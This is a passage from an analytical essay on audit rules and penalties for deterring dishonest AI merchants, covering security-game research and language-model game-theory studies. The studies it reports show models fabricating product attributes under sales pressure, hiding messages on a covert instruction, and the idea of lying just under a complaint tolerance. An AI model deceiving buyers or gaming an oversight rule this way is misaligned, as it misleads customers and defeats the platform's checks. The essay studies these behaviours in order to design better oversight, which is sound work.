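The second merchant is loosely based on psychological research, used by Pita and colleagues, in which people who are unsure of some probabilities lean towards treating all the outcomes as equally likely. A merchant that gives a quarter of its weight to an even chance of an audit, and the rest to the true rate, perceives a true rate of 0.1 as $0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.2$. It stays honest whenever the true rate is above 0.1, even where lying would gain it more, and the platform prefers it to a rational merchant. The third merchant might be a firm that plans to close next week. It gains 2 from a lie whether or not anyone audits it, so its best response is always to lie, and the threat of an audit cannot deter it.

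A platform therefore only needs an AI agent to lie less when audits become more likely, even if the agent reasons poorly about them. Testing whether language models do this requires observing them under more than one rule. At an audit rate of 0.2, the noisy merchant with $k = 1$ and the merchant that ignores the rule both lie in half their listings. If the platform tells a random half of its merchants that their rate is now 0.5, and enforces that rate, the noisy merchants in that group will lie in about 5 percent of their listings, while those that ignore the rule will still lie in half.

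A harsher penalty also helps the platform only if the merchant responds to the rule; otherwise it only makes the fines larger. If an audited lie leaves the merchant with a payoff of −18 instead of −8, then with $k = 1$ the platform's best audit rate drops to about 0.31 and its own payoff rises from −0.61 to −0.36.

Suppose a share $s$ of merchants lie whatever the audit rate, and the rest are rational. At any audit rate $p$ from 0.2 up, the platform gets $-p - 5(1-p)s$. If $s$ is below one fifth, auditing at the 0.2 threshold is still the best rule, but if $s$ is above one fifth, the platform should audit everything. When 10 percent of merchants always lie, the 0.2 rule gives the platform −0.6, which is much worse than the −0.2 it would get if every merchant were rational but better than the −1 it would get by auditing everything.

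### Rules that allow for mistakes

There are several compromises between trusting the follower completely and not trusting it at all. One is COBRA, an algorithm by Pita and colleagues, which assumes that the follower may choose any action within $\varepsilon$ of its highest payoff and finds the rule with the best worst-case payoff for the leader. If $\varepsilon$ is 2.5 in the audit game, the platform has to make lying worse than honesty by 2.5, which requires an audit rate of 0.45. COBRA can also assume that the follower leans towards equal probabilities, like the second merchant in the table above.

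Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, worked out the theory of a closely related idea. Write $BR_\delta(x)$ for the follower actions whose payoff is less than $\delta$ below the best one. The leader solves

$$\max_x \; \min_{y \in BR_\delta(x)} u_L(x,y).$$

The leader doesn't have to know why the follower fails to choose its best response. The follower might misread the rule, calculate badly, or have payoffs slightly different from those the leader wrote down. As $\delta$ grows, the set includes more actions, and the leader's payoff, which is at most the Stackelberg payoff, falls towards the guaranteed payoff.

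For small $\delta$ the fall is gradual, and the proof also shows how to build a safer rule. The leader mixes its textbook commitment with another that makes the desired response *clearly* best. In the audit game, always auditing makes honesty better than lying by 8. The platform can therefore use the textbook rate with probability $1 - \delta/8$ and audit for certain with probability $\delta/8$, which comes to an overall rate of

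$$0.2\left(1 - \frac{\delta}{8}\right) + \frac{\delta}{8} = 0.2 + \frac{\delta}{10}.$$

Each unit of tolerance adds 0.1 to the platform's costs. In general, if all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and $\delta$ is smaller than $\Delta$, the leader loses at most $\delta/\Delta$ compared with the Stackelberg payoff. Here $\Delta$ is the margin by which the leader can make *any* chosen follower action better than all the others.

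Gan and colleagues also construct a game in which the textbook rule and the maximin rule each fall short of the robust rule by at least a quarter of the payoff scale, so neither is a safe substitute. But the robust rule is hard to compute. An algorithm may have to consider every possible set of near-best responses, and with $n$ follower actions there are about $2^n$ of them. Even approximating the rule closely is NP-hard in general. This hardly matters to a platform that sorts listings into "honest" and "lie", but it would matter if the platform distinguished fifty kinds of lie.

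A rule of this kind offers no protection against mistakes larger than $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$. Pita, John and colleagues (2012) proposed a more gradual method, called MATCH, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*. It limits the leader's loss from a follower's mistake to $\beta$ times the follower's own loss. A very large $\beta$ gives the textbook rule, and $\beta = 0$ gives the leader its guaranteed payoff. With $\beta = 1$, the platform should audit about 47 percent of listings. At that rate, a lie lowers the merchant's and the platform's payoffs by 2.67 each.

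The last approach is to estimate $k$ from data and compute the best rule for a quantal follower with that $k$. In the table below, each rule faces four kinds of merchant:

| Rule | Audit rate | Rational merchant | Noisy merchant, $k=1$ | Lies half the time | Always lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.2 | −0.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −4.2 |
| COBRA, $\varepsilon = 2.5$ | 0.45 | −0.45 | −0.66 | −1.83 | −3.2 |
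| MATCH, $\beta = 1$ | 0.47 | −0.47 | −0.64 | −1.8 | −3.13 |
| Quantal, $k = 1$ | 0.53 | −0.53 | −0.61 | −1.71 | −2.88 |
| Maximin | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The three compromises give similar audit rates, all close to the 0.45 that suited a merchant judging the platform by ten past listings. The platform does about 0.3 worse with them than with the textbook rule if the merchant is rational, and about 1.5 better if it is noisy. But all three do worse than auditing everything if the merchant doesn't respond to the rule, because they depend on deterrence.

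### Pirates, doors and guards

Most of the evidence on how people respond to such rules comes from *security games*, where a defender commits to a random schedule of patrols and an attacker picks a target. Early systems scheduled patrols at Los Angeles airport (ARMOR) and air marshals on flights. Later ones planned Coast Guard patrols, fare inspections on public transit and patrols against poachers. Most of these systems assumed perfectly rational adversaries, as Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) note in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategies Against Human Adversaries in Security Games*. The Coast Guard's system, PROTECT, was the first deployed system to use quantal response.

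*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that in one class of these games, including the one behind ARMOR, the defender's Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. A defender who doesn't know whether attackers have been watching can therefore use it either way. However, this doesn't help against an attacker who has watched carefully and then chooses badly.

Attacks on airports are too rare to show how attackers respond to a schedule, so researchers tested the rules on volunteers. In the 2010 COBRA study, engineering students at the University of Southern California tried to steal treasure from behind one of eight doors, while three pirates guarded the doors at random. Each door had its own rewards and penalties for both sides, which the students could see. Each point was worth 15 cents, and students earned $13.09 on average. The main comparison had 178 students,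 with 40 playing each version of the game. The researchers varied the rewards, the pirates' rule, and how much of the rule the students saw: nothing, 5 past rounds, 20 past rounds, or the exact probability of a guard at each door.

The versions of the game that showed students the exact probabilities are the closest to a published audit rate. Under the first set of rewards, the textbook rule gave the pirates an average of −2.19 per game, while a version of COBRA gave −0.33. Both scores are negative because three pirates can't guard all eight doors. The students knew the exact probabilities under both rules, so the difference came from how they responded to them. That version of COBRA still assumed that students' beliefs leaned towards equal probabilities, even though the true ones were on the screen.

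The researchers chose the first three sets of rewards so that small mistakes by the students would hurt the pirates, most in the first set and least in the third. In the third, with exact probabilities, the textbook rule beat all the others by a statistically significant margin, although the researchers later found settings for COBRA that did better. The fourth set was zero-sum, which makes the textbook rule, the maximin rule and COBRA without the lean towards equal probabilities identical. The experiment therefore shows that textbook rules can fail badly against people when the follower's small mistakes greatly reduce the leader's reward, as they do in the audit game, but not that these rules always fail.

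The 2012 study of MATCH was larger, with 363 people recruited online, 8,823 games and 104 sets of rewards. All the participants saw the guards' exact probabilities. The study compared MATCH, with $\beta$ fixed at 1, against the best rule for a quantal follower, then the leading method. In 100 new sets of rewards, the results were:

| Outcome | Sets of rewards |
|---|---|
| MATCH significantly better | 42 |
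| No significant difference | 52 |
| Quantal rule significantly better | 6 |

The quantal model also described the participants poorly. A statistical test rejected its predicted pattern of choices in 83 of the 100 sets. One possible explanation is that $k$ was wrong, since the researchers had taken a single value, 0.75, from earlier work. They therefore re-estimated $k$ for 15 of the sets where MATCH had won and had 41 people play those games again. MATCH was still significantly better in 8 sets, neither rule was significantly better in the other 7, and the test rejected the quantal model in all 15. The comparison between the rules is biased toward MATCH because it included only sets MATCH had already won, and the inventors of MATCH ran it. These problems don't explain the quantal model's poor fit as easily.

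Later models no longer assume that people compute expected payoffs. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016), a survey, describes one called SUQR. It keeps the quantal formula but replaces the expected payoff with a weighted sum of what the person can see, such as the chance of a guard, the reward and the penalty. Researchers estimate the weights from people's choices. In the audit game, a merchant who chooses this way might react strongly to the penalty and barely to the audit rate. If the platform then made Becker's trade, halving its audits and doubling the fine, this merchant would become more honest, while one with the opposite weights would start lying.

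These estimates may not apply in other settings. When the MATCH researchers estimated $k$ again for 15 sets of rewards, it ranged from 0.01, which is almost random choice, to 1.39, even though only the numbers on the gates had changed. A platform that measured how its electronics merchants respond to audits would have to measure again for clothing merchants.

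## How do language models behave as followers?

A prompted model can fail to choose its best response for at least four reasons. It may miscalculate the payoffs, fail to connect a penalty with its own action, or follow the wording of its prompt instead of the payoffs. Its training may also have given it a disposition, such as fairness or caution, that outweighs the payoffs.

A platform would have to handle each of these differently. If the model miscalculates, the platform can make honesty better by a clear margin, as the robust rules do. If the model misses the link between a lie and its penalty, a harsher penalty does nothing until someone explains the link in the prompt. If the model responds mainly to wording, the text the platform displays may matter more than its audit rate. If the model is disposed to be honest, the rule may be unnecessary.

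### Getting the sum wrong

Mistakes are easiest to spot in a game where the best action doesn't depend on what anyone else does. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidders can't do better than bidding their true value. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 such auctions with each of two models. Llama 4 Scout (released in April 2025) bid its value of 90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) did so once, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. The bidder with the highest value still won every auction, so these errors probably cost it little. In the audit game, too, a small error matters only when the audit rate is close to the threshold of 0.2.

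Newer models do well in games of this kind. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models, from GPT-4o Mini (July 2024) to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (both early 2026), on 38 standard games. In auctions, matching pennies and similar games, the models generally played close to the theoretical solution, and their scores differed little.

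However, these games are common in economics textbooks. Teo (2026) argues in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that a model may recall the known solution from its training text instead of working it out from the payoffs. If so, good scores on famous games are weak evidence of how a model would respond to a marketplace's own penalty schedule, which no textbook covers.

Teo looked for signs of retrieval in a second work, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026). It uses six sizes of one model family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (September 2024), from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Teo tested 360 settings by combining the six sizes with five levels of output randomness, two levels of compression, three prompt framings, and versions with and without *instruction tuning*, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

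One of the two games was the "beauty contest". Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to average 50 picks 33, one who expects them to pick 33 picks 22, and so on down to 0, the only Nash equilibrium. Human players average about 37. Larger Qwen models mostly picked lower numbers, as if they took more of these steps, but two sizes broke the pattern. One was the 32-billion-parameter model, which picked 44.44 at every level of randomness. That is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model may have taken two steps starting from 100 instead of 50. Teo concludes that training fixes each model's reasoning depth, and that the model applies this depth to a type of game without computing the answer for the particular game.

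Models also fail at more basic tasks, such as counting. A merchant model that has to infer the audit rate from a record of past listings must count them. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) asked 23 models to count the zeros in a table of 150 digits, and their average accuracy was 27 percent. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 85 percent. The tables were images and the researchers capped the length of the answers, so plain text would probably be easier. Still, a platform that wants a model to know its audit rate should publish the number.

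### Missing the link between act and consequence

Teo's other game tests whether models adjust to what other players do. In each of ten rounds, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays every player 0.4, so a contributor loses 0.6 per token while the group gains. People typically start by giving about half. As they see others hold back, they cut their contributions, by 0.91 tokens a round in the data Teo used. The Qwen models instead raised their average contributions by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round, depending on the model's size.

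When the prompt stated how much the other players gave on average, the largest model's contribution rose by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token they gave, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. So the model responded to a number in the prompt but did not seem to revise its play over the rounds. This suggests that a platform's message such as "we audited your last listing and withheld 8" could influence a model more than a smaller balance alone.

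Teo also ran a version in which players could pay to punish one another. Punishment raises contributions among people, but it didn't among the models. The models often punished players who had contributed, and an agent punished for contributing has no reason to contribute more. The result therefore can't show whether the models failed to connect the punishment with what they had done.

Some evidence suggests that models can learn from consequences. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (January 2026) put a language model in a two-firm market against a rival that never changed its output. Such a rival resembles a Stackelberg leader, except that it doesn't announce its commitment. The model tried various strategies over 100 periods and gradually settled on its best response. But the rival played only one strategy, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have changed its behavior under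 a different rule.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) varies the rule in a bargaining game, which makes it one of the closest tests of a model as a follower. Two agents split 100 tokens in proportion to the valuations they state publicly, so an agent can get more by exaggerating its private valuation. The researchers subtracted a penalty of 0, 80 or 250 from the score of an agent that misstated its valuation. Because only 100 tokens are available, a lie can never gain enough to offset the penalty of 250.

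Five of the six models lied less as the penalty rose. These five all reason at length before answering, and their standardized slopes of lying against the penalty were between −0.16 and −0.40. The sixth, a Llama model that doesn't reason at length first, had a nearly flat slope of −0.022. (Llama's last generation dates from April 2025.) The lack of reasoning might explain the difference, but only one model of this kind was tested, so there could be other explanations. The experiment also doesn't show whether Llama failed to connect the penalty with lying or made the connection but miscalculated.

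The same models responded much less to incentives in a sales task. Each model had a list of a product's true features and known defects, and answered a buyer's five factual questions about it. The number of false or misleading answers depended mainly on how bad the product was (a slope of 0.087) and barely on the incentive (0.010). This task is closer to a merchant writing a listing than the bargaining game is, but its incentive was a reward for doing the job well, with no penalty for lying.

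### Same payoffs, different words

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Words Matter*, Kořínek and Štekerová (2026) had four models play 25 rounds in every pairing, under a neutral prompt, a positively worded one and one about hunger. The payoffs were the same under all three prompts, but the wording made a statistically significant difference in 13 of the 16 pairings. Positive wording raised cooperation by 4 to 9 percentage points, and the hunger prompt raised it by up to 80.

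The models were Llama 3.2 and 3.3 (both late 2024), Qwen3 (April 2025) and a Mistral model. The wording strongly affected Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, the newer of the two Llamas, but hardly affected Llama 3.2. The hunger prompt arguably changed the real stakes even though the points stayed the same, because a starving player has different interests. This is less of a concern for the positive wording, which had a much smaller effect.

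The language of the prompt can also matter. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models that did well in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in English often did badly in Vietnamese, and vice versa. The models included GPT-4o and Mistral Large, both from 2024.

More recent models are still sensitive to wording. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers how much models would pay for hotel features from their choices. A longer description of the harbor view nearly doubled the inferred amount for Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) and more than quadrupled it for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, both from 2024. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro, all from 2026. Cues about pleasure instead of practical use changed how often the models chose a premium product, much as they do with people,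 but the models' sensitivity to price and quality matched people's less closely.

A merchant's prompt will usually contain text from both the platform and the operator. The hunger result suggests that an operator's sentence such as "this business will close unless the listing sells" could influence the merchant more than a published audit rate.

### Tips, threats and prices

Popular advice says that chatbots work better if the user offers a tip or makes a threat. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, tested this advice on five models released between July 2024 and April 2025, including GPT-4o and o4-mini. They added eight lines, one at a time, to difficult exam questions, including an offer of a trillion dollars and a threat to kick a puppy. On 198 doctoral-level science questions, with 25 trials each, only 5 of the 40 comparisons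 with the plain prompt were statistically significant, and the differences were small. On single questions, accuracy rose by as much as 36 percentage points or fell by as much as 35, with no way to predict which.

Belotti and colleagues got the same result with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (both early 2026). Promising money for each correct answer made no detectable difference across eight tasks. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), the small model Mistral 7B (May 2024) reported higher motivation before a task when offered money (85 rather than 81), but its performance fell from 5.11 to 5.01.

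*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) addresses the possibility that the models were already doing their best by using writing tasks with room to improve, such as essays and grant abstracts. Urging the models to do better improved their work, and so did asking them to play a relevant role. Offering them outcomes that they consistently chose over others in pairwise comparisons did not. A model can therefore rank outcomes coherently without producing better work for the ones it ranks highest.

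Penalties may influence a model even if tips don't. A penalty for lying changes which listing is best, so it calls for a different choice rather than more effort, whereas a tip for a correct answer doesn't change which answer is best. Prices are a better comparison than tips because they also affect which option is best.

Most models respond to prices. *PriceBench* (2026) measured how booking agents trade off price, quality and brand, and found that 21 models were clearly less likely to choose an option as its price rose. GPT-5.4 was among the most sensitive to price. Price had almost no effect on the choices of two small models, Phi-2 (December 2023) and Gemma 3 1B (March 2025). But in an earlier test, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), even doubling a product's price had only a modest effect on the agents' choices, and the order in which products appeared significantly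 affected the choices of 13 of 17 models.

Models also differ in how they respond to price cuts. For about half of the 21 models, a cut of a given number of dollars had the same effect at any starting price. For the other half, the effect depended on the percentage cut. If penalties work like prices, which nobody seems to have tested, raising a fine from $80 to $90 would influence a model of the first kind as much as raising it from $8 to $18. For a model of the second kind, the increase from $80 to $90 would have far less effect than the increase from $8 to $18.

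### Dispositions from training

Affonso found the largest differences between models in games of cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano (August 2025) to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size or reasoning ability. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated between 69 and 72 percent of the time.

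Qwen provides clearer evidence that training is the cause, because Teo could compare versions of the same model with and without instruction tuning. The tuned versions contributed more at the start of the public goods game, and instruction tuning affected these initial contributions more than any other setting did.

The last round of a repeated game shows what a model does when nobody can retaliate. Teo found no last-round defection in Qwen 2.5. Even when the prompt pointed out the final round, the 32-billion-parameter model gave its usual amount at all but one level of randomness. It gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, so the amount it gave depended on the type of game but not on the round.

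Teo contrasts this with Affonso's benchmark, where the models supposedly all switch to defecting in the last round, and suggests that larger models have learned to reason backward from the end. But Affonso's results are more mixed. Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) cooperated in more than half of its games through round 9 and in none in round 10. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in about 57 percent of final rounds, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round. The Claude models are not small, so size can't be the whole explanation.

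Which of these models is the best follower? Affonso had them play against fixed strategies, such as *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A leader could commit to tit-for-tat as a rule. In Affonso's standard version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, three simplified versions of the models' behavior would score as follows:

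| Follower's behavior | Resembles | Follower gets | Leader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | GPT-5 Nano | 14 | 9 |
| Cooperates until round 10, then defects | Gemini 3 Pro | 32 | 27 |
| Always cooperates | Claude Opus 4.6, roughly | 30 | 30 |

The follower's best response here is to defect only in the last round. Game theory predicts constant defection when both players are rational and neither can commit, but against a committed leader it is the worst of the three strategies for both sides. The model that plays most like the textbook prediction is therefore the worst follower. The leader does best when the follower forgoes the gain from defecting in the last round.

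The prompts gave the models the payoffs and the history but not the opponent's strategy, so the models had to guess the rule. Affonso ran only one trial of each combination for the larger models. Some of the Claude models' last-round defections were presumably retaliation, since those models almost always defected after an opponent did.

A model's disposition can also lead it to disregard instructions. Zaman and colleagues gave models an inbox to sort and a hidden instruction to bury messages on a certain topic, such as billing complaints. Claude almost never did so, even when the prompt explicitly permitted manipulation. With that permission, four of the other five models buried messages on the topic noticeably more often than other messages. In a marketplace, a model like Claude might refuse to write false listings whatever the audit rate. It would be as unresponsive to audits as the merchant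 that lies out of habit, but the platform would benefit from its behavior.

### An equilibrium between prompts

Zhu (2025), in *LLM-Stackelberg Games*, adapts the theory to such followers. Each player has a language model and chooses a prompt for it. The leader's prompt $x$ produces a message $m$. The follower sees the message, chooses its own prompt $y$, and its model then produces an action $d$ with probability

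$$\gamma_D(d \mid m, I_D, y),$$

where $I_D$ is the follower's private information. The model is a fixed probability distribution over outputs, so it doesn't optimize anything. The optimization consists of choosing the prompt with the highest expected payoff.

In a *reasoning equilibrium*, each side uses the prompt that is best for it, given the other side's prompt. The *behavioral equilibrium* is the pair of output distributions that these prompts produce. A companion chapter, *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2025), presents this alongside a version based on Nash equilibrium.

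This matches the split between operator and model. Suppose an operator in the audit game can choose between an eager prompt, which makes the model lie in 60 percent of listings, and a careful one, which makes it lie in 5 percent. If the model lies with probability $L$ and the platform audits at rate $p$, the operator's expected payoff is $L(2 - 10p)$. The operator therefore wants as few lies as possible once $p$ is above 0.2, the same threshold as before, even though the model never calculates anything. At an audit rate of 0.21, the operator picks the careful prompt and the platform's expected payoff is about −0.41. At 0.19, the operator picks the eager prompt and the platform's payoff falls to about −2.62. The 5 percent of lies that remain under the careful prompt lower the platform's payoff by about 0.2 per listing.

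However, Zhu's formal definition holds the follower's prompt fixed while the leader compares its own options. The leader therefore anticipates how the model's output will change with the message, but not that the operator might respond by rewriting the prompt. The threshold matters in this example only because the operator might do that.

Zhu also covers a leader that doesn't know the follower's model. The leader picks one guess from a family of guesses about how the follower responds, then plays its best strategy under that guess. In a *conjectural* equilibrium, the leader's guess is the one in the family closest to the follower's true behavior, averaged over the messages the leader actually sends.

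That last condition can hold even when another rule would be better for the platform. For example, a platform facing the noisy merchant with $k = 1$ might consider only guesses in which the audit rate has no effect on lying. If it audits about 34 percent of listings, the merchant lies in 20 percent of all listings, so the guess that the merchant lies 20 percent of the time at any audit rate fits the data perfectly. Under that guess, every audit rate gives the platform −1, so it has no reason to change. This satisfies Zhu's definition, but the platform could get −0.61 by auditing 53 percent. It doesn't learn this because it never observes the merchant under another rule.

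The formalism has a precisely defined term for a model's behavior but doesn't specify what that behavior is. Zhu's example is a phishing attack in which one model writes a fraudulent email and another decides whether its recipient clicks on the link. The attack's 25.4 percent success rate is the product of two probabilities, 0.94 and 0.27, which Zhu assumed and did not measure with a real model.

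Other papers with "Stackelberg" in their titles don't necessarily fill this gap. In *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026), for example, the follower is a model trained to respond to the leader's signals, rather than a prompted language model. To estimate $\gamma_D$ for a marketplace, researchers would have to keep the operator's prompt fixed, change the announced audit rate, and count the lies. The bargaining game with three penalties comes close, but its penalties were certain, so the models never had to weigh the probability of getting caught.

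### Would better reasoning help the platform?

Stronger models seem more responsive. The five reasoning models in the bargaining game reacted to the penalty, and the largest Qwen model reacted most to what others contributed. But this is only a loose pattern, since the eight most price-sensitive models in *PriceBench* include both GPT-5.4 and Gemma 2 9B, a small model from June 2024.

Playing closer to the Nash equilibrium is also not the same as playing a best response. Teo cites a study in which advanced models picked about 18 in the beauty contest, while people picked 37 on average. Against human opponents, the winning number would be about 25, so the models would have reasoned too many steps ahead.

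As with the noisy merchant, a platform that adjusts its rule to the merchant's choices does better when those choices are more precise. Better reasoning would also help a merchant follow a complicated penalty schedule or work out which claim led to a fine.

But a precise merchant also finds every gap in the rule. A model that can identify the last round can also identify the last listing before an account closes, when a bad reputation no longer matters. With merchants that are honest by disposition, the platform could stop auditing and get a payoff of 0. If a new version of the model weighed the payoffs instead, the platform would get −5 until it noticed the change, and at best about −0.2 after it resumed auditing.

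A model's disposition to cooperate can change a lot between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, Affonso measured cooperation rates of 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini, 38.5 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) and 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini (August 2025). Cooperation rose in Google's models, from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, released within about a year of each other. An operator can switch versions by editing one line of code, and the platform may not know.

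Capable merchants may also respond to each other. When *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* replaced the fixed rival with a second language model, prices rose above the Nash level and stayed there. A platform that had tuned its rule on one merchant at a time would not have anticipated this.

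## Can a reputation penalty make language-model merchants honest?

In a preprint from July 2026, Yang and colleagues tried to make language-model merchants honest by lowering the reputation of those that drew complaints. The penalty alone hardly changed how often the merchants made things up. When merchants that had lost reputation also received a short note with an instruction to undo their last change, they made things up far less. Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest, but their experiment can't rule out that the merchants were simply following the note.

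### A market where lying wins sales

Each merchant in the simulation represents a real brand and repeatedly revises the listing for one product. Yang and colleagues took the products from catalogs covering 3,350 brands and 793,678 items, so they could check every claim against a full record of the product's attributes. Each listing starts with some true attributes missing. The merchant can leave the gap, fill it truthfully or invent something. The *fabrication rate* is the share of a merchant's added attributes that the product's record doesn't support. The platform sees only how many buyers complain and never sees these records.

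The merchants were Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released between late 2024 and mid-2025. Anyone can download and run the first two, while OpenAI and Google offer the other two only as a service. In each round, a merchant saw its rivals' listings, its own star rating and sales, and its earlier notes to itself. Its prompt set the goal of maximizing long-run sales and explained that buyers prefer listings with more desirable attributes and that sales depend on reputation. The merchant had to work out the crucial link that false claims lead to complaints and complaints lower the rating, because the prompt left it out.

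Yang and colleagues concentrated on crowded markets, where many merchants sell nearly the same product and inventing a feature is the easiest way to stand out, so these merchants had an unusually strong reason to lie. Fabrication was negligible when a merchant sold something its rivals didn't. A platform full of distinctive products might therefore have much less of it.

### Asking for honesty

Yang and colleagues first tried a prompt that told the models to list only genuine attributes and then included a line about beating the competition. The models still fabricated 63 to 80 percent of what they added. The researchers then compared six wordings of the instruction: the original, a polite request, a strict prohibition, an ethical appeal, a checklist and a warning about consequences.

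| Competitive pressure in the prompt | Fabrication with no honesty instruction | Fabrication across the six wordings |
|---|---|---|
| The only objective is to beat rivals | 82–99% | 43–93% |
| Any missing attribute loses the sale | 65–88% | 52–83% |

Only the warning about buyer complaints, a lower reputation and a penalty for the merchant made a large difference, and only for the two closed models. Under the first kind of pressure, it reduced fabrication to 48 percent for GPT-4.1 mini and 43 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Gemma and Llama stayed at 81 and 72 percent.

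The merchants in this test had contradictory instructions, so the result is less damning than it looks. One prompt made beating competitors the "ONLY objective", and the other ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could reasonably take to cover the honesty instruction above it. The test shows that these models tend to favor sales when instructions to sell and to be honest conflict. An operator who wanted honest listings wouldn't write either prompt, but the many operators who want sales may get deceptive listings without asking for them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimized models to win customers in a simulated market, and a 6.3 percent gain in sales came with 14 percent more deceptive marketing, despite explicit instructions to stay truthful.

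Yang and colleagues also had the four models act as shoppers. Each chose between an honest listing and a copy of it padded with invented features. Gemma picked the padded listing 80 percent of the time when it had one invented feature and more often when it had more. The other three almost always picked it. The shoppers couldn't check the claims, and the prompt asked them to judge by the listed attributes and the price, so they had no reason to prefer the shorter listing, and their choices don't show that they were gullible. Still, the platform can't count on such buyers to avoid lying merchants when they buy, so it has to rely on what they report afterward.

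### Turning complaints into a penalty

Some complaints are mistakes. Write $p_{\text{false}}$ for the chance that a satisfied buyer complains, $p_{\text{det}}$ for the chance that a misled one does, and $f$ for the share of buyers who relied on a false claim. The expected complaint rate is then

$$D = f\,p_{\text{det}} + (1-f)\,p_{\text{false}} = p_{\text{false}} + f\,(p_{\text{det}} - p_{\text{false}}).$$

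Suppose that 5 percent of satisfied buyers complain and half of misled buyers do. An honest merchant then has a complaint rate of 5 percent, and a merchant that misleads half its buyers has a rate of 27.5 percent.

The simplest penalty lowers a merchant's reputation by $cD$, where $c$ sets the strength. Reputation runs from 0 to 1, which the merchant sees as zero to five stars. With $c = 3$, an honest merchant would lose 0.15 a round, or three quarters of a star, before counting the slow natural recovery that the simulation allows. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues forgive complaints up to a tolerance

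$$\tau = p_{\text{false}}(1 + m),$$

where $m$ is a safety margin. If $m$ is 0.2, the tolerance in the example is 6 percent, and an honest merchant with the usual share of unfair complaints loses nothing.

The second correction deals with trusted sellers. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers who see a high rating are less likely to complain when a listing misleads them, perhaps because they blame themselves or a one-off error. From the curve they assumed for this effect, they derived a correction of $\lambda \approx 3.6$, which means that a flat penalty would be about 4.6 times weaker for a top-rated seller than for one at the bottom. Multiplying the penalty by $1 + \lambda r$, where $r$ is the merchant's reputation, is meant to make up the difference. The full rule, which they call CARP, is

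$$P = c\,(1 + \lambda r)\,\max(0,\; D - \tau).$$

The example in the table uses $c = 3$ throughout. For the top-rated liar, the chance that a misled buyer complains is 4.6 times lower, or about 11 percent.

| Merchant | Complaint rate | Penalty $cD$ | With the tolerance | With both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5% | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Misleads half its buyers, lowest rating | 27.5% | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
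| Misleads half its buyers, top rating | 7.9% | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.27 |

The two corrections partly work against each other. The multiplier would exactly offset the missing complaints if every complaint were genuine and the platform forgave none. But the platform applies the same tolerance to every merchant, so it forgives most of the few complaints that a trusted liar receives. In this example, the trusted liar's penalty is less than half the low-rated liar's.

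Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, found evidence in eBay's records that buyers complain less about trusted sellers. They studied negative ratings that buyers had left by mistake and later removed, because such ratings change how a seller looks without reflecting anything the seller did. After one of these mistakes, other buyers became more likely to rate the seller, and more of their ratings were negative. This fits the direction of the correction, since buyers seem less likely to complain about a seller with a spotless record. It doesn't establish whether the right multiplier is 4.6 or 1.5, and the answer could easily vary between product categories.

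The tolerance also protects small merchants less well than large ones. In the example, a merchant with 20 buyers exceeds the 6 percent tolerance if two of them complain. This would happen to an honest merchant in about a quarter of rounds. Two unfair complaints would lower a top rating by 0.55, or nearly three stars, because the multiplier that increases the penalty for trusted merchants who lie also increases it for honest ones who are unlucky. A real platform would need to widen the tolerance for small merchants or wait for more sales before judging them.

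### The lie that fits under the tolerance

Any tolerance leaves room for some lying. A merchant that understood the rule perfectly would mislead just enough buyers to bring its complaint rate up to $\tau$. Setting $D = \tau$ gives

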